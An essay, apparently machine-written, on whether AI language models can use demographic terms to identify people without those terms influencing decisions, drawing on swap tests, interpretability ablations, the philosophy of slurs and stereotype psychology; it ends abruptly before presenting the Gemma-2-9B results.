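# Whether an AI can speak in demographic terms without judging people by them

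## What it means to name a group without judging by it

Demographic terms, such as "woman", "Black", "elderly" and "disabled", describe people by sex, race, age, religion or disability. They help a listener find the right person in a room or the right file in a pile. They also call to mind beliefs about the group, and a listener may make a stereotyped inference by drawing a conclusion about one person from those beliefs. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, so they can pick up the beliefs along with the words. The question is whether a model can keep using the words while basing its decisions about people on something else.

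Suppose a recruiter types this to an assistant: "The Black woman interviewed on Tuesday left her folder. Which application is hers, and should she go to the second round?" The assistant needs the words "Black" and "woman" to tell which of Tuesday's candidates the recruiter means. It doesn't need them to judge her application, and they shouldn't affect its judgment, even if it answers both questions in the same sentence.

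Some notation helps. Write g for the group information in the case (here, that the applicant is a Black woman), x for everything else in the file, u for what the model says and d for what it decides. The utterance u may depend on g and often must. The decision should satisfy

d(g, x) = d(g′, x) for every other group g′.

The swap test checks whether a decision changes when only the group information in the file is changed. If it does, group membership is a decision feature, meaning something the system represents that, when changed, changes the system's decision.

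### The swap test in practice

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) swapped identity words in sentences and compared the scores from software that flags toxic comments. An ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. These scores are easy to compare because each is a single number. A chatbot's reply is harder to compare because it mixes demographic terms with judgments, and a correct reply about a woman will contain "she" where the reply about a man contains "he". In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore let names and pronouns differ between the two replies. They require only that the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone have about the same probabilities.

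Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran a test similar to the folder request. They swapped the patient's gender throughout 100 short medical cases and put two kinds of question to two of Meta's Llama models. When asked "Is this patient male?", the models changed their answers after the swap in 87% and 96% of cases, as they should. They were also asked whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed tests and referrals. The swap changed these triage answers no more than a harmless rewording of the case did. A test of only 100 cases could miss a small effect, but the contrast with the question about gender is very large.

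That set of cases leaves out conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, where the answer should depend on the patient's sex. A model that passed the swap test there would be giving bad advice. Demir and colleagues therefore sort requests into three classes: invariant when both versions deserve the same answer, dependent when a good answer needs the group information, and agnostic when either approach would do. They concede that the sorting depends on contestable judgments about when a group should matter. Garg and colleagues ran into the same problem with insults. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so giving both the same score would fail the people the insult targets. The aim is therefore to remove the group's influence where it is irrelevant and keep it where it is relevant, which is also how Shan and Mueller (2025) define bias reduction in *Measuring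 Mechanistic Independence*. In the folder request, finding the application is a dependent task and the second-round decision is an invariant one.

The test needs more care than the equation suggests, because models also change their answers for trivial reasons. On 919 medical exam questions, Yang and colleagues found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time after a gender swap and 14.1% of the time after a paraphrase of a single sentence, so the first figure doesn't show bias by itself. They therefore compare each swap with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the words.

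Counting changed decisions can also hide an effect. The same researchers had Qwen3-32B sort professional biographies into professors and nurses. Switching a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn an even chance into one of about 38%, but it changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. For most of the biographies the odds were far from even, so the drop rarely changed the answer. A recruiter who ranks applicants by score, or whose applicants are mostly borderline, would notice the effect much more. When a decision is based on a score, d should therefore be the score.

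Some scholars of discrimination object to the idea behind the test. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that calling an act "discrimination" both describes and condemns it, so showing that a different group label would have changed the result is not enough to detect it. On this view, detecting discrimination also requires an account of the social practices that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of what fairness requires given those practices. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question a common way around this difficulty, which is to treat the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and equate that with discriminatory treatment.

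This seems right as a warning against treating a passed swap test as a certificate of fairness, but it is a weaker objection to the test as a measurement. Garg and colleagues point out that they edit words in a text, not people's actual identities. The edited file is a real input, and the model gives a real answer to it. The tester still has to decide which words belong to g. If "Christians" becomes "Jews" in "Christians go to church," the sentence still refers to a Christian place of worship. A first name on an application raises the same problem. The tester can count it as group information and swap it, or count it as part of the file and leave it, and the two choices may give different results.

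### Three kinds of separation

Naming and deciding can be separate in three ways. The separation is *behavioural* when the system passes the swap test, which an outsider can check from inputs and outputs alone. It is *representational* when naming and deciding draw on different internal features, and establishing this requires looking inside the system. It is *architectural* when no path carries g to whatever makes the decision, as when an office strips group terms from the file before a separate program scores it (called blinding).

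Architectural separation guarantees behavioural separation, since a program that never receives g cannot respond to a change in g. Representational separation does not, because a model could store "Black woman" twice, using one copy to find the folder and the other to score the application. Naming and deciding would then use different features, but the decision would still depend on the group. A model could also store a single copy that it uses for naming and that has no effect on the decision, even though it computes the decision from the same set of numbers. A small calculation shows how this is possible.

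### One representation, two readers

A language model splits text into pieces, roughly words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each piece, called the activation, which is often several thousand entries long. Each layer uses this list to compute a contribution, which it adds to the list. Many concepts, such as gender, seem to correspond to directions, which are lines in the space of activations along which the concept varies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

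Shrink the activation to two numbers. Let g be 1 if the file describes a Black woman and 0 if it does not. Let x now stand for the two numbers that the rest of the file contributes, and let v be the direction for the group. The activation is

h = x + g·v.

The part of the model that names people reads h with a vector m: it multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives m·h. The part that decides reads the same h with another vector, w:

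w·h = w·x + g(w·v).

The group affects the decision only through the last term, so the decision is independent of the group exactly when w·v = 0, meaning w is perpendicular to v.

Take v = (1, 0), m = (1, 0) and a file with x = (0, 3). The activation is (1, 3) if the file describes a Black woman and (0, 3) otherwise. Naming reads 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so the model can pick out the folder. With w = (0, 2), the decision score is 6 both times. Now let w be (0.5, 2). Then w·v = 0.5, and the score is 6.5 for the Black woman and 6 for anyone else with the same file. If the second round takes everyone above 6.25, the group alone settles who gets in. If it takes everyone above 5, both applicants get in, and a count of changed decisions would show nothing, much as with the biographies. (An entry of −0.5 would make the same shift count against her.)

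Both v and m were the same in the two cases. Naming used the same stored information in each, and only w determined whether the decision used it. So finding group information inside a model, even in the activations that produce the decision, does not show that the decision depends on it.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports something similar in the language model Mistral-7B, which was prompted to answer opinion surveys as a member of various groups, such as Asian Hindus or young Democrats. At certain places inside the model, the distances between groups correlated with how differently real members of those groups answer, by up to 0.63 after correction for the many places searched. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Representing group differences but barely using them was a failure in this task, where the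 model was supposed to use the group, but it would be welcome in hiring. The experiments that altered the model's internals covered only this model, and they did find a causal route for one pair of attributes, race combined with political ideology.

A real model also does more than multiply two numbers. The layers after h transform it nonlinearly and recombine it, so the effective w can differ between applications, and the group might affect the model's output on some applications but not others.

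Researchers also have to find the vector v. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a property from the model's activations. But a probe can succeed by using information that the model never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) demonstrates this with a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed the output up to 27% of the time. The figure was 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

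Another way is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises non-zero entries. Each entry is a feature with its own direction, and people can often work out what it stands for from the texts that activate it. Single neurons are harder to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

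Once researchers have a feature or direction, they can intervene on it. Ablation removes it by setting a sparse-autoencoder feature to zero or by subtracting h's component along v. Steering adds a multiple of v to h to strengthen or weaken the concept. In the example, ablating v turns (1, 3) into (0, 3). The score under w = (0.5, 2) drops from 6.5 to 6, which removes the bias, but the naming readout also drops to 0, so the model can no longer pick out the folder. Changing w back to (0, 2) would remove the bias and keep the naming. Steering by 2v turns (1, 3) into (3, 3), which raises the biased score to 7.5 but leaves the score under w = (0, 2) at 6.

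Interventions of this sort are the way to establish influence. However, Barez and colleagues note that a model may hold the same information elsewhere, so unchanged behaviour after an ablation does not prove that the information had no influence.

### Proxies

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hiring manager who examines the internals of a résumé screener to see whether it relies on names, demographic characteristics or geographic cues. Postcodes, colleges and dialects don't name a group, but they can be proxies for one because they can predict who belongs to it.

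None of the three separations guards against them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply, and a screening program rejects only the graduates of one college. If 40 of the Black applicants and 5 of the white applicants went there, the program passes 60 Black applicants and 95 white applicants. The program never receives anyone's race, so the separation is architectural. Changing the race on a file doesn't change the result, so the separation is also behavioural. Whatever the assistant uses to find the right folder plays no part in the screening, so the separation is representational as well. In the two-number example, the college would be part of x, so the condition w·v = 0 would have no bearing on it.

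Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of a certain race like red cars too, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge them, even if it never asks about race.

Let a driver's taste for red cars be x = g + a, where a is aggressiveness and g is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others. Two drivers with a = 1 carry the same risk, but x is 2 for the member and 1 for the other driver. A price equal to x therefore charges the member double. A price equal to x − g charges both drivers 1, but the insurer needs to know race to compute it. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model, a standard regression on both race and car colour gives the fair result. But this fair price fails the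 swap test, because changing g from 1 to 0 while holding x at 2 raises the price from 1 to 2. The unfair price passes because it depends only on x.

The two verdicts differ because the swap test holds x fixed, while the criterion that Kusner and colleagues propose lets x change along with g. Their criterion compares the driver with the person he or she would have been as a member of another group, including a weaker taste for red, so it detects the proxy. It also needs a causal model of how group membership shapes everything else in the file. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and for a job application such a model would be very hard to defend. The swap test needs only a second copy of the file with a few words changed. It measures the influence of the group information itself, so a recruiter worried about colleges and postcodes has to examine those separately.

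## What using a group term commits a speaker to

In the two-number example, a model correctly described someone as a Black woman, while her race and sex had no effect on its decision. One argument that this is impossible for anyone who understands the words fails, though it comes closer to the truth for slurs than for ordinary group terms. It relies on an influential view of meaning, on which understanding a word means being ready to draw certain inferences from it. The argument is that if the inferences that go with "woman" or "Black" include stereotypes, then people who understand these words are disposed to stereotype, and so is a model that has learned to use them properly.

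### Mentioning, referring and endorsing

Suppose a reference letter describes an applicant as elderly. An assistant could tell the recruiter that the letter contains the word "elderly", which mentions the word without applying it to anyone. It could write that the elderly applicant's folder is at reception, which uses the word to refer to her. Or it could write that she is elderly and will therefore struggle with the new software. Only this last statement endorses a stereotyped inference from the word.

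A speaker can refer to someone using a description that is false of them. Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, imagines a guest at a party who sees an interesting-looking person holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" Even if the glass holds only water, the guest has asked about that man, and anyone who knows him can answer. Donnellan contrasts the guest with the chairman of a teetotallers' union, who hears that a man at the union's party is drinking a martini and asks the same question. If everyone there is drinking water, the chairman has asked about nobody, because the chairman wants to know who is drinking, whereas the guest uses the description only to point the man out. Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, replied that the guest refers to the man but the guest's words, strictly speaking, do not, though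 on either account the listener can tell whom the guest means.

The recruiter who asks about the folder is like the guest. If the woman interviewed on Tuesday turns out to be of Indian descent, the assistant may still find her folder, because a mistaken description can still identify her.

A speaker can use a description without believing it. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose. Two people may both know that a man's glass holds water and still accept the description "the man drinking a martini", because it lets them quickly say something true about him. An assistant can accept a recruiter's description in the same way, using it only to find a file.

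Even so, Swanson (2015) argues in *Slurs and Ideologies* that using a word normally implies that it is acceptable to use it there, whether morally, legally or as a matter of conversation. He compares words with tools. When Swanson was a child, his grandfather wouldn't open a paint can with a screwdriver in front of him, because that would have suggested that this was a proper way to open one. Speakers can sometimes cancel the implication, as when a lawyer explains that she is speaking as a friend.

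On this account, a recruiter who writes "the Black woman interviewed on Tuesday" implies that race and sex are an acceptable way to identify her. Identifying her this way seems fine if the recruiter has forgotten her name, but less so if the name is on the screen. In both cases, the recruiter is making a claim about how to refer to her, not about how good her application is.

### The argument from understanding

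The argument against separating naming from judging goes as follows:

1. To understand a word is to be disposed to draw the standard inferences from it.
2. The standard inferences from a group term include the stereotype of the group.
3. So anyone who understands a group term is disposed to stereotype members of the group.

*Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* describes a general view behind the first premise, that to mean something by a word, or to have a concept, is to be disposed to do something, such as infer in a certain way. Philosophers called inferentialists hold that a word's meaning depends on the inferences people draw with it.

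Their best-known example of a group term is "Boche", a French insult for Germans from the time of the First World War. Dummett (1973), in *Frege: Philosophy of Language*, distinguished the grounds for applying a word from the consequences of applying it. The ground for calling someone a Boche is that he is German. The consequence is that he is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. The word therefore links two claims that many people would never connect directly:

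x is German → x is a Boche → x is cruel.

Each arrow looks like something a person learns in learning the word, and together they lead from a nationality to a vice. (As Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, points out, Dummett wanted to illustrate the difference between grounds and consequences and wasn't offering a theory of slurs as a social phenomenon.)

Brandom (1994), in *Making It Explicit*, concluded that anyone who rejects the inference from "German" to "cruel" must refuse to use the word "Boche". Denying that there are any Boche would amount to denying that there are any Germans, and saying that there are Boche but they aren't cruel would contradict what using the word commits the speaker to. If "woman" worked like this, a fair-minded speaker would have to give it up, and an assistant could not even repeat it back when saying whose folder it had found.

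Williamson (2003), in *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, replied that this analysis confuses different kinds of rules and leads to implausible claims about who understands the word. People who despise xenophobia know what "Boche" means, which is why it offends them, but they won't infer that a man is cruel because he is German. McCullagh (2011), in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, laid out the objection in steps. Some people who reject the two inferences still understand statements containing "Boche". That understanding lets them have thoughts that involve the concept, such as that John believes Klaus is a Boche. Anyone who can have such thoughts has the concept. So a person can have the concept without accepting the inferences.

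McCullagh considers this argument sound but thinks inferentialists can accept it. They can distinguish using a concept directly, as John does when he calls Klaus a Boche, from using it to report what someone else says or thinks. Only the direct use would then require accepting the inferences. An online forum moderator relies on something like this distinction when she records that a post calls its target a Boche. She has to understand the insult to record it, but she isn't insulting anyone.

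Recanati rejects a different step, denying that understanding a word is enough for having the corresponding concept. That might protect a theory of concepts from Williamson's objection, but it doesn't help the argument about stereotypes, because if people can understand a word without having its concept, then understanding the word doesn't require whatever dispositions come with the concept.

Another reply accepts the first premise but avoids the conclusion. *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech*, an annotated bibliography (Popa-Wyatt 2020), summarises Esa Diaz-Leon's proposal that a slur means roughly "someone who ought to suffer discrimination because of certain bad traits". On this proposal, bigots and non-bigots who understand the slur are disposed to draw the same inferences about anyone who fits that description, but they disagree about whether anyone does. Non-bigots believe that nobody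 does, so the disposition never leads them to a conclusion about a real person.

Williamson, quoted in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts* (Foster 2024), holds that "Lessing was a Boche" and "Lessing was a German" are true in exactly the same circumstances. On his account, "Boche" also implies that Germans are cruel, much as "polite but honest" suggests a contrast that "polite and honest" does not. This has the awkward result that "Lessing was a Boche" is true, since Lessing was German. Eva Picardi held instead that the insult is part of what the speaker says, so a listener can refuse to endorse the statement. *Refusing to Endorse* (Penco 2018) defends her criticism of Williamson. The two sides disagree about what makes the sentence objectionable, but both can agree that a listener may understand it and reject the slander.

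### Being committed and being caused to infer

*Neopragmatist Inferentialism and Derogatory Terms* (Mühlebach 2021) is the fullest recent defence of inferentialism about such words. Mühlebach replies to Williamson that understanding a word requires knowing which inferences a community of speakers treats as correct, but not being willing to draw them. A person can know which inferences these are and still think the community is wrong, on the evidence or morally. But a speaker who applies the word to someone becomes committed to those inferences.

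In her account, a commitment is something other people can hold a speaker to, even if the speaker has never thought of it. She imagines a British boy, Sebastian, who complains after the First World War that there are too many Boche in town. He may have picked up the word from other children and have little idea what it implies about Germans. He is still committed to that implication, much as a person who signs a contract without reading it is bound by its terms. She adds that understanding comes in degrees, and a historian may understand Sebastian's commitment better than he does.

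A word can also lead listeners to infer something that the speaker hasn't committed to. Someone who hears that a nurse is on the way may expect a woman, although "nurse" doesn't imply that the person is one.

This distinction shows why the argument from understanding fails. Its first premise could mean that to understand a word is to know what its users commit themselves to. That is plausible, but it implies at most that a person who understands a group term knows the stereotype and is answerable for it if he uses a term that carries it. The premise could instead mean that understanding a word causes a person to draw the inference. The conclusion would then follow, but the premise would be false, because some people understand "Boche" and infer nothing about Germans. The argument looks convincing only if "disposed to draw the inference" changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion.

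Both questions arise for a language model. People can hold a company to the commitments in a sentence its chatbot wrote, regardless of how the chatbot produced it. Whether a group term changes the model's decision is a causal question, which the swap test addresses directly.

### Four words

The second premise is that a group term's standard inferences include the stereotype. Brandom's remark about taking back a claim suggests a rough way to check this, which is to see whether a speaker can apply the term and deny the stereotype without contradicting himself.

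A speaker can plainly call someone a woman without judging her by it. In "She's a woman and a brilliant engineer", the second description doesn't retract anything implied by the first. "She's a woman but a brilliant engineer" does sound prejudiced, but the prejudice comes from the word "but", which signals a contrast. Calling someone a woman commits the speaker to her being an adult human being, not to any view about her engineering.

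The inferences attached to a word can also change while the word stays in use. Two centuries ago, many English speakers would have inferred from "woman" that a person was unfit to vote. Later speakers dropped the inference and kept the word, an option that Brandom's advice about "Boche" leaves out. Mühlebach cites "rape", which people long thought could not apply within a marriage. Once they recognised that wives have sexual rights of their own, they changed the grounds for applying the word.

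She is more cautious about present-day group terms than the check would suggest. Speakers once thought certain English words for Asian people were purely descriptive, but using them committed a speaker to treating those people as exotic or less civilised. Most speakers stopped using the words when this became widely known. She lists "woman", "disabled" and "immigrant" among the terms whose relation to derogation people still have to work out. A word that seems innocent to most of its users could therefore turn out to be derogatory.

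"Black" passes the check as easily as "woman" does, because a speaker can call someone Black and reject every stereotype of Black people without contradiction. But different communities use the word differently, and Mühlebach argues that some political disputes over it are disputes about its meaning. A neutral word can also pick up negative associations through use. A boy in a wealthy Californian town once asked Swanson for the polite term for people from Mexico, because he had so often heard people say "Mexican" with contempt that he thought it was a slur. He had learned a stereotype along with an ordinary word from how people used it, and a language model can do the same.

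The stereotype premise is most plausible for slurs. A speaker who calls someone the most notorious English slur for Black people and adds that he thinks no less of Black people has done roughly what Brandom described. Mühlebach argues that people who use this slur are committed to the claim that Black people are inferior to white people, and to treating them accordingly. Unlike Dummett, she thinks a belief in inferiority is already among the grounds for applying the slur. On her account, bigots use the word because they already hold that belief, rather than using it to move from a neutral fact about someone's race to contempt.

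According to Popa-Wyatt, Robin Jeshion denies that stereotypes are part of what slurs mean, because listeners may not share the speaker's stereotype, many stereotypes include neutral or flattering traits while slurs are purely negative, and some slurs have no stereotype attached. Jeshion accepts that hearing a slur often brings a stereotype to mind, but treats this as an effect of the utterance. On this view, a slur can make listeners think of a stereotype without committing the speaker to it, which explains why merely mentioning a slur can do harm. Mühlebach replaces a letter in the slurs she discusses because seeing them may revive memories of violence, even though mentioning them endorses nothing. Swanson adds that a mention can call up racist ideas for a good purpose, as when James Baldwin wrote out a slur in a letter warning his nephew not to believe what it implies about him.

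"Inner city" names part of a city, not a group of people, and "an inner-city school with excellent results" is not a contradiction. But Stanley (2015) argues in *How Propaganda Works* that American public debate has tied such phrases to stereotypes of Black people, and that the phrases can evoke those stereotypes even when the speaker means no harm.

An experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley (2005), in *Playing the Race Card in the Post–Willie Horton Era*, supports him. They asked white Americans whether the government should spend money on prisons or on antipoverty programmes. Half were asked about prisons for "violent criminals" and the other half about prisons for "violent inner city criminals". Racial attitudes shaped people's answers much more when the question included "inner city", even though the phrase commits a speaker to almost nothing about race. A rule that barred an assistant from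 using demographic terms would not cover the phrase.

### Whether a slur has a neutral counterpart

Replacing a slur with its polite equivalent seems to let a speaker refer to a group without expressing contempt. Williamson's account supports this, since it holds that "Boche" and "German" refer to the same people. Foster argues that slurs and polite terms are related more loosely, like "chick flick" and "romantic comedy". Both phrases call up similar stereotypes and apply to many of the same films, but some people called the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters* a chick flick, and presumably nobody thought it was a romantic comedy.

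Foster collected internet posts in which people apply one term of such a pair but withhold the other. They do this in both directions, with slurs and with mild terms such as "gamer" and "mom jeans". Some writers say that a person belongs to a group but doesn't deserve the slur for it. Others apply a slur to someone outside the group. One post, for example, used an anti-Chinese slur for Vietnamese people.

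She also compares how speakers respond to correction. A man who calls *Ghostbusters* a chick flick can concede that it isn't a romantic comedy and still insist that it is a chick flick. If he had called it a romantic comedy, he could not concede that it isn't one and still insist that it is. Similarly, a father who uses a slur for lesbians about his daughter may learn that she is bisexual and stand by the slur. Listeners understand him, which would be puzzling if the slur simply meant "lesbian" with contempt added.

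The posts show that people talk this way, but not how often, and a defender of Williamson could dismiss many of them as loose or exaggerated speech. Still, they are better evidence than a philosopher's sense of what a slur means. Nunberg warns that scholars who don't use slurs are guessing about other people's speech when they judge invented examples. Mühlebach reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that many derogatory terms have no neutral counterpart, and that the supposed counterparts are often too complicated to count as neutral.

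If Foster is right, replacing a slur with a polite term may change who a sentence is about. It may also leave the stereotype in place, because people who use a slur tend to attach the same beliefs to the polite word. A model that learned "Black" partly from their writing would have been trained on text that pairs the word with those beliefs. Removing slurs from a model's vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that its judgments have changed.

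### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

Williamson's counterexamples show that people can understand a word without accepting its inferences, but not that the word leaves their judgments unaffected. In *Stereotypes and Prejudice* (1989), Devine tested whether it does. She first asked 40 white American students to list the features of the cultural stereotype of Black people, whether or not they believed them. High and low scorers on a measure of prejudice produced much the same lists, so students could know the stereotype without endorsing it.

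In a second study, Devine flashed 100 words to the side of where students were looking, too briefly for them to read. For some students, 80 of the words related to Black people, and for others only 20 did. All then read about a man named Donald, whose race was not stated and whose behaviour could seem hostile or merely assertive. The 80-word group rated him as more hostile, at about 7.5 against 6.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. This was also true of low-prejudice students. Devine concluded that the stereotype comes to mind automatically in anyone who knows it, and that people who reject it have to override it deliberately. In a third study, low-prejudice students who wrote down their thoughts about Black people, anonymously and with time to reflect, were much less likely to describe them as hostile.

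If that conclusion held, it would support something close to the argument from understanding, because knowing the stereotype would be enough to make a person apply it, at least for a moment. But Devine's flashed words included stereotyped traits, such as "lazy", as well as names for the group. Lepore and Brown (1997), in *Category and Stereotype Activation*, flashed only words for the group. High-prejudice participants then judged a person more harshly, while low-prejudice participants were more favourable. When Lepore and Brown added stereotyped words like Devine's, they got her result. So seeing the group term alone did not lead everyone to apply the stereotype, even though everyone knew it.

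The method has run into trouble as well. Devine borrowed the story about Donald from an experiment by Srull and Wyer (1979), in which people who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) repeated that experiment in 22 laboratories with 5,610 people and found a difference of 0.08 points. They used unscrambled sentences, not flashed words, so this isn't a direct test of Devine's study. It does make a difference of 0.6 points in a small sample look much less secure. The first study, which used no priming, is unaffected, and it is the one that bears on understanding. People who know a stereotype equally well can differ in whether they endorse it. (Stated views are an imperfect guide to behaviour, and language models too can disavow stereotypes and still show them in their decisions.)

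With ordinary objects, too, people can name things differently and still largely agree on which ones are similar. Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999), in *Knowing versus Naming*, showed 60 household containers to speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentine Spanish. The English speakers' most common names were "jar" for 19 of the containers, "bottle" for 16 and "container" for 15. Chinese speakers used a single name for 40 of them. Spanish speakers used one name for 28 and divided the other 32 among fourteen names. But the three groups largely agreed when they sorted the containers by similarity. Chinese speakers could give two containers the same name and still see the kind of difference that English speakers mark with "jar" and "bottle".

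This is good evidence that people's judgments don't simply follow from the words they use. It is weaker evidence about group terms, because people grow up hearing stereotypes about groups but not about containers. A person might keep names and judgments separate for containers but not for people.

### What category words are for

Two essays from the discussion site LessWrong make the best case that calling someone by a group term leads people to draw inferences about them, even when the term is no insult. In *Sneaking in Connotations*, Yudkowsky (2008) invents the word "wiggin", which the dictionary defines as a person with green eyes and black hair. People also associate wiggins with crime, though the dictionary doesn't mention it. A speaker points out a man's green eyes and black hair, calls him a wiggin, and warns that he'll steal the silverware next. If the speaker had said outright that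 green-eyed people with black hair are thieves, someone might have asked for evidence, but when he uses the word, the claim goes unchallenged. The structure is the same as Dummett's, with eye and hair colour as the grounds and theft as the consequence.

Davis (2019) explains in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* that people group things together because knowing some of a thing's features lets them predict others. Calling an animal a fish leads a listener to expect gills and cold blood, so a speaker who counts dolphins as fish will mislead listeners about a dolphin's body. On this view, speakers can't redraw categories however they please without making listeners' predictions worse, and a category that supported no predictions would have little use.

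That account works well for words that inform a listener, but less well for words that only identify someone. "The man in the blue hat" can be the best way to pick someone out in a crowded room even if blue hats predict nothing. And the recruiter wants the assistant to leave out certain predictions that a demographic term supports when it judges an application, not to give up all of them.

Leaving group membership out of a judgment can make it less accurate. Suppose that 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another can do a certain job, and that a work test gives the right result 90% of the time. Among 100 applicants from the first group, 27 capable people and 7 others pass, so someone who passes has a 79% chance (27/34) of being capable. Among 100 from the second group, 18 capable people and 8 others pass, so the chance is 69% (18/26). Even after the test, the two groups' chances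 differ by 10 percentage points. If the test is right 99% of the time, the chances become 98% and 96%.

If the group figures are correct, an employer who treats the two candidates alike therefore gives up some predictive information. The case for doing so is moral and often legal, and it holds even if group membership is predictive. The calculation also shows that finding out more about each candidate reduces the loss of information. If the group figures are a false stereotype, using them only adds errors.

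### What listeners infer

A label can affect a listener's judgment even when it doesn't affect the speaker's. Gelman and Heyman (1999), in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, told 115 children aged five and seven about people with unusual habits. Some children heard that a girl named Rose "eats carrots whenever she can", and others that she "is a carrot-eater". The children who heard the noun were more likely to think that she had eaten carrots in the past, would go on eating them, and would do so even if her family tried to stop her. Both descriptions gave almost the same information about her diet, but the noun made the habit sound like part of who she was.

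The children had presumably never heard of carrot-eaters, so a label can have this effect without conveying an established stereotype. The sentence around the label matters too. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012), in *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism*, introduced four-year-olds and adults to "Zarpies", an invented group whose members varied in race, sex and age. Some heard general statements such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", and others heard the same facts about one Zarpie at a time. The general statements made both children and adults more likely to think of Zarpies as a distinct kind of people with inborn traits. The name "Zarpie" appeared in both kinds of statement, so the difference came from the generalisation.

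The recruiter's assistant could pass a swap test and score an application without any influence from race or sex, but still write, "The Black woman's application shows strong technical skills." The score would be fair, but the sentence would draw the recruiter's attention to her race and sex while her skills are being judged. The assistant could use her name instead.

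## Recognising a group and stereotyping it inside a language model

A speaker can use ordinary group terms without stereotyping the group, but a trained model may not separate naming from stereotyping. If it used the same features to recognise "Ming" as a likely Asian name and to guess that an engineer is Asian, removing the stereotype would also damage the recognition. Shan and Mueller tested for this in Gemma-2-9B by switching off features and measuring recognition and stereotyping before and after.

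### Names, jobs and degrees

Each prompt listed eight words for the model to label. In the name tasks, the words were first names and the labels were either four races (Black, White, Asian and Hispanic) or two genders. The 400 names included 50 for each combination of race and gender. Shan and Mueller measured recognition by accuracy, the share of names to which the model gave the expected label.

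In the profession tasks, the words were 41 job titles, such as "nurse", "sheriff" and "CEO", and the labels were the same. A job title has no race or gender, so a consistent lean towards one group counted as a stereotype. A fifth task was about the level of education each job needs, from high school to a doctorate. Some jobs do need more education than others, so the standard of comparison was US labour statistics.

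The model wrote each label either after the name ("Jack - White") or before it ("White - Jack"). Because language models write from left to right, the model had already written the name when it produced the label in the first order, but not in the second. With labels last, it got 94.9% of races and 87.3% of genders right. Putting labels first lowered its accuracy by almost 7 percentage points on race and barely at all on gender.

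Across all jobs, the model assigned the race labels fairly evenly, from 28% White to 19% Asian, but the race it assigned to each job followed stereotypes.

### Choosing which features to switch off

Shan and Mueller ranked the model's sparse-autoencoder features in two ways and switched off the top 100 in each layer.

Attribution ranks features by their effect on the answer. For a feature f, the indirect effect is

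IE = log p(y | f) − log p(y | do(f = 0)),

where y is the first piece of text the model writes after the dash, and do(f = 0) means forcing the feature to zero and letting the rest of the model respond. Suppose the model gives "Female" a probability of 80% after "nurse", and 60% with the feature switched off. Then IE = ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29, so the feature pushes the model towards "Female". An exact calculation would need a separate run for every feature. Shan and Mueller instead estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as a feature rises from zero to its actual value.

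Correlation ranks features by how closely their activity tracks a group label, such as "Asian". A feature could respond to nearly every name that the model labels Asian without affecting the label. A feature could also help produce the label without representing any group. Shan and Mueller therefore tried two further sets of features, those on both the correlation and attribution lists and those on the attribution list only.

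They also chose features on one task and tested them on another. For example, they could find the features that mattered most for labelling names, then switch those features off while the model labelled jobs.

### Bias as distance from an even split

Each job came up eight times, in different lists. To score the labels it received, Shan and Mueller used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution P is from a reference distribution R:

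KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)],

where the sum runs over the labels c. For race and gender, the reference was an even split. If the model labels a job female 7 times in 8, the score is

0.875 × ln(0.875/0.5) + 0.125 × ln(0.125/0.5) ≈ 0.316 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If it labels the job female 6 times in 8, the score is 0.131. A single changed label has cut the measured bias by 59%.

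The published scores are in bits because they use base-2 logarithms. A job that always gets the same gender scores 1 bit, and one that always gets the same race scores 2 bits. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect percentage changes.

An even split is a debatable target, since a model that matched each job's actual workforce would still count as biased. Random answers also lower the score. A model that chose among the four races at random would average about 0.32 bits with eight labels per job, well below the 0.910 that Gemma-2-9B scored. An ablation that only damaged what the model knows about sheriffs would therefore look like a success. Accuracy on names is a partial check, because general damage should lower it too.

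### What the ablations changed

These are the main results for the label-last order:

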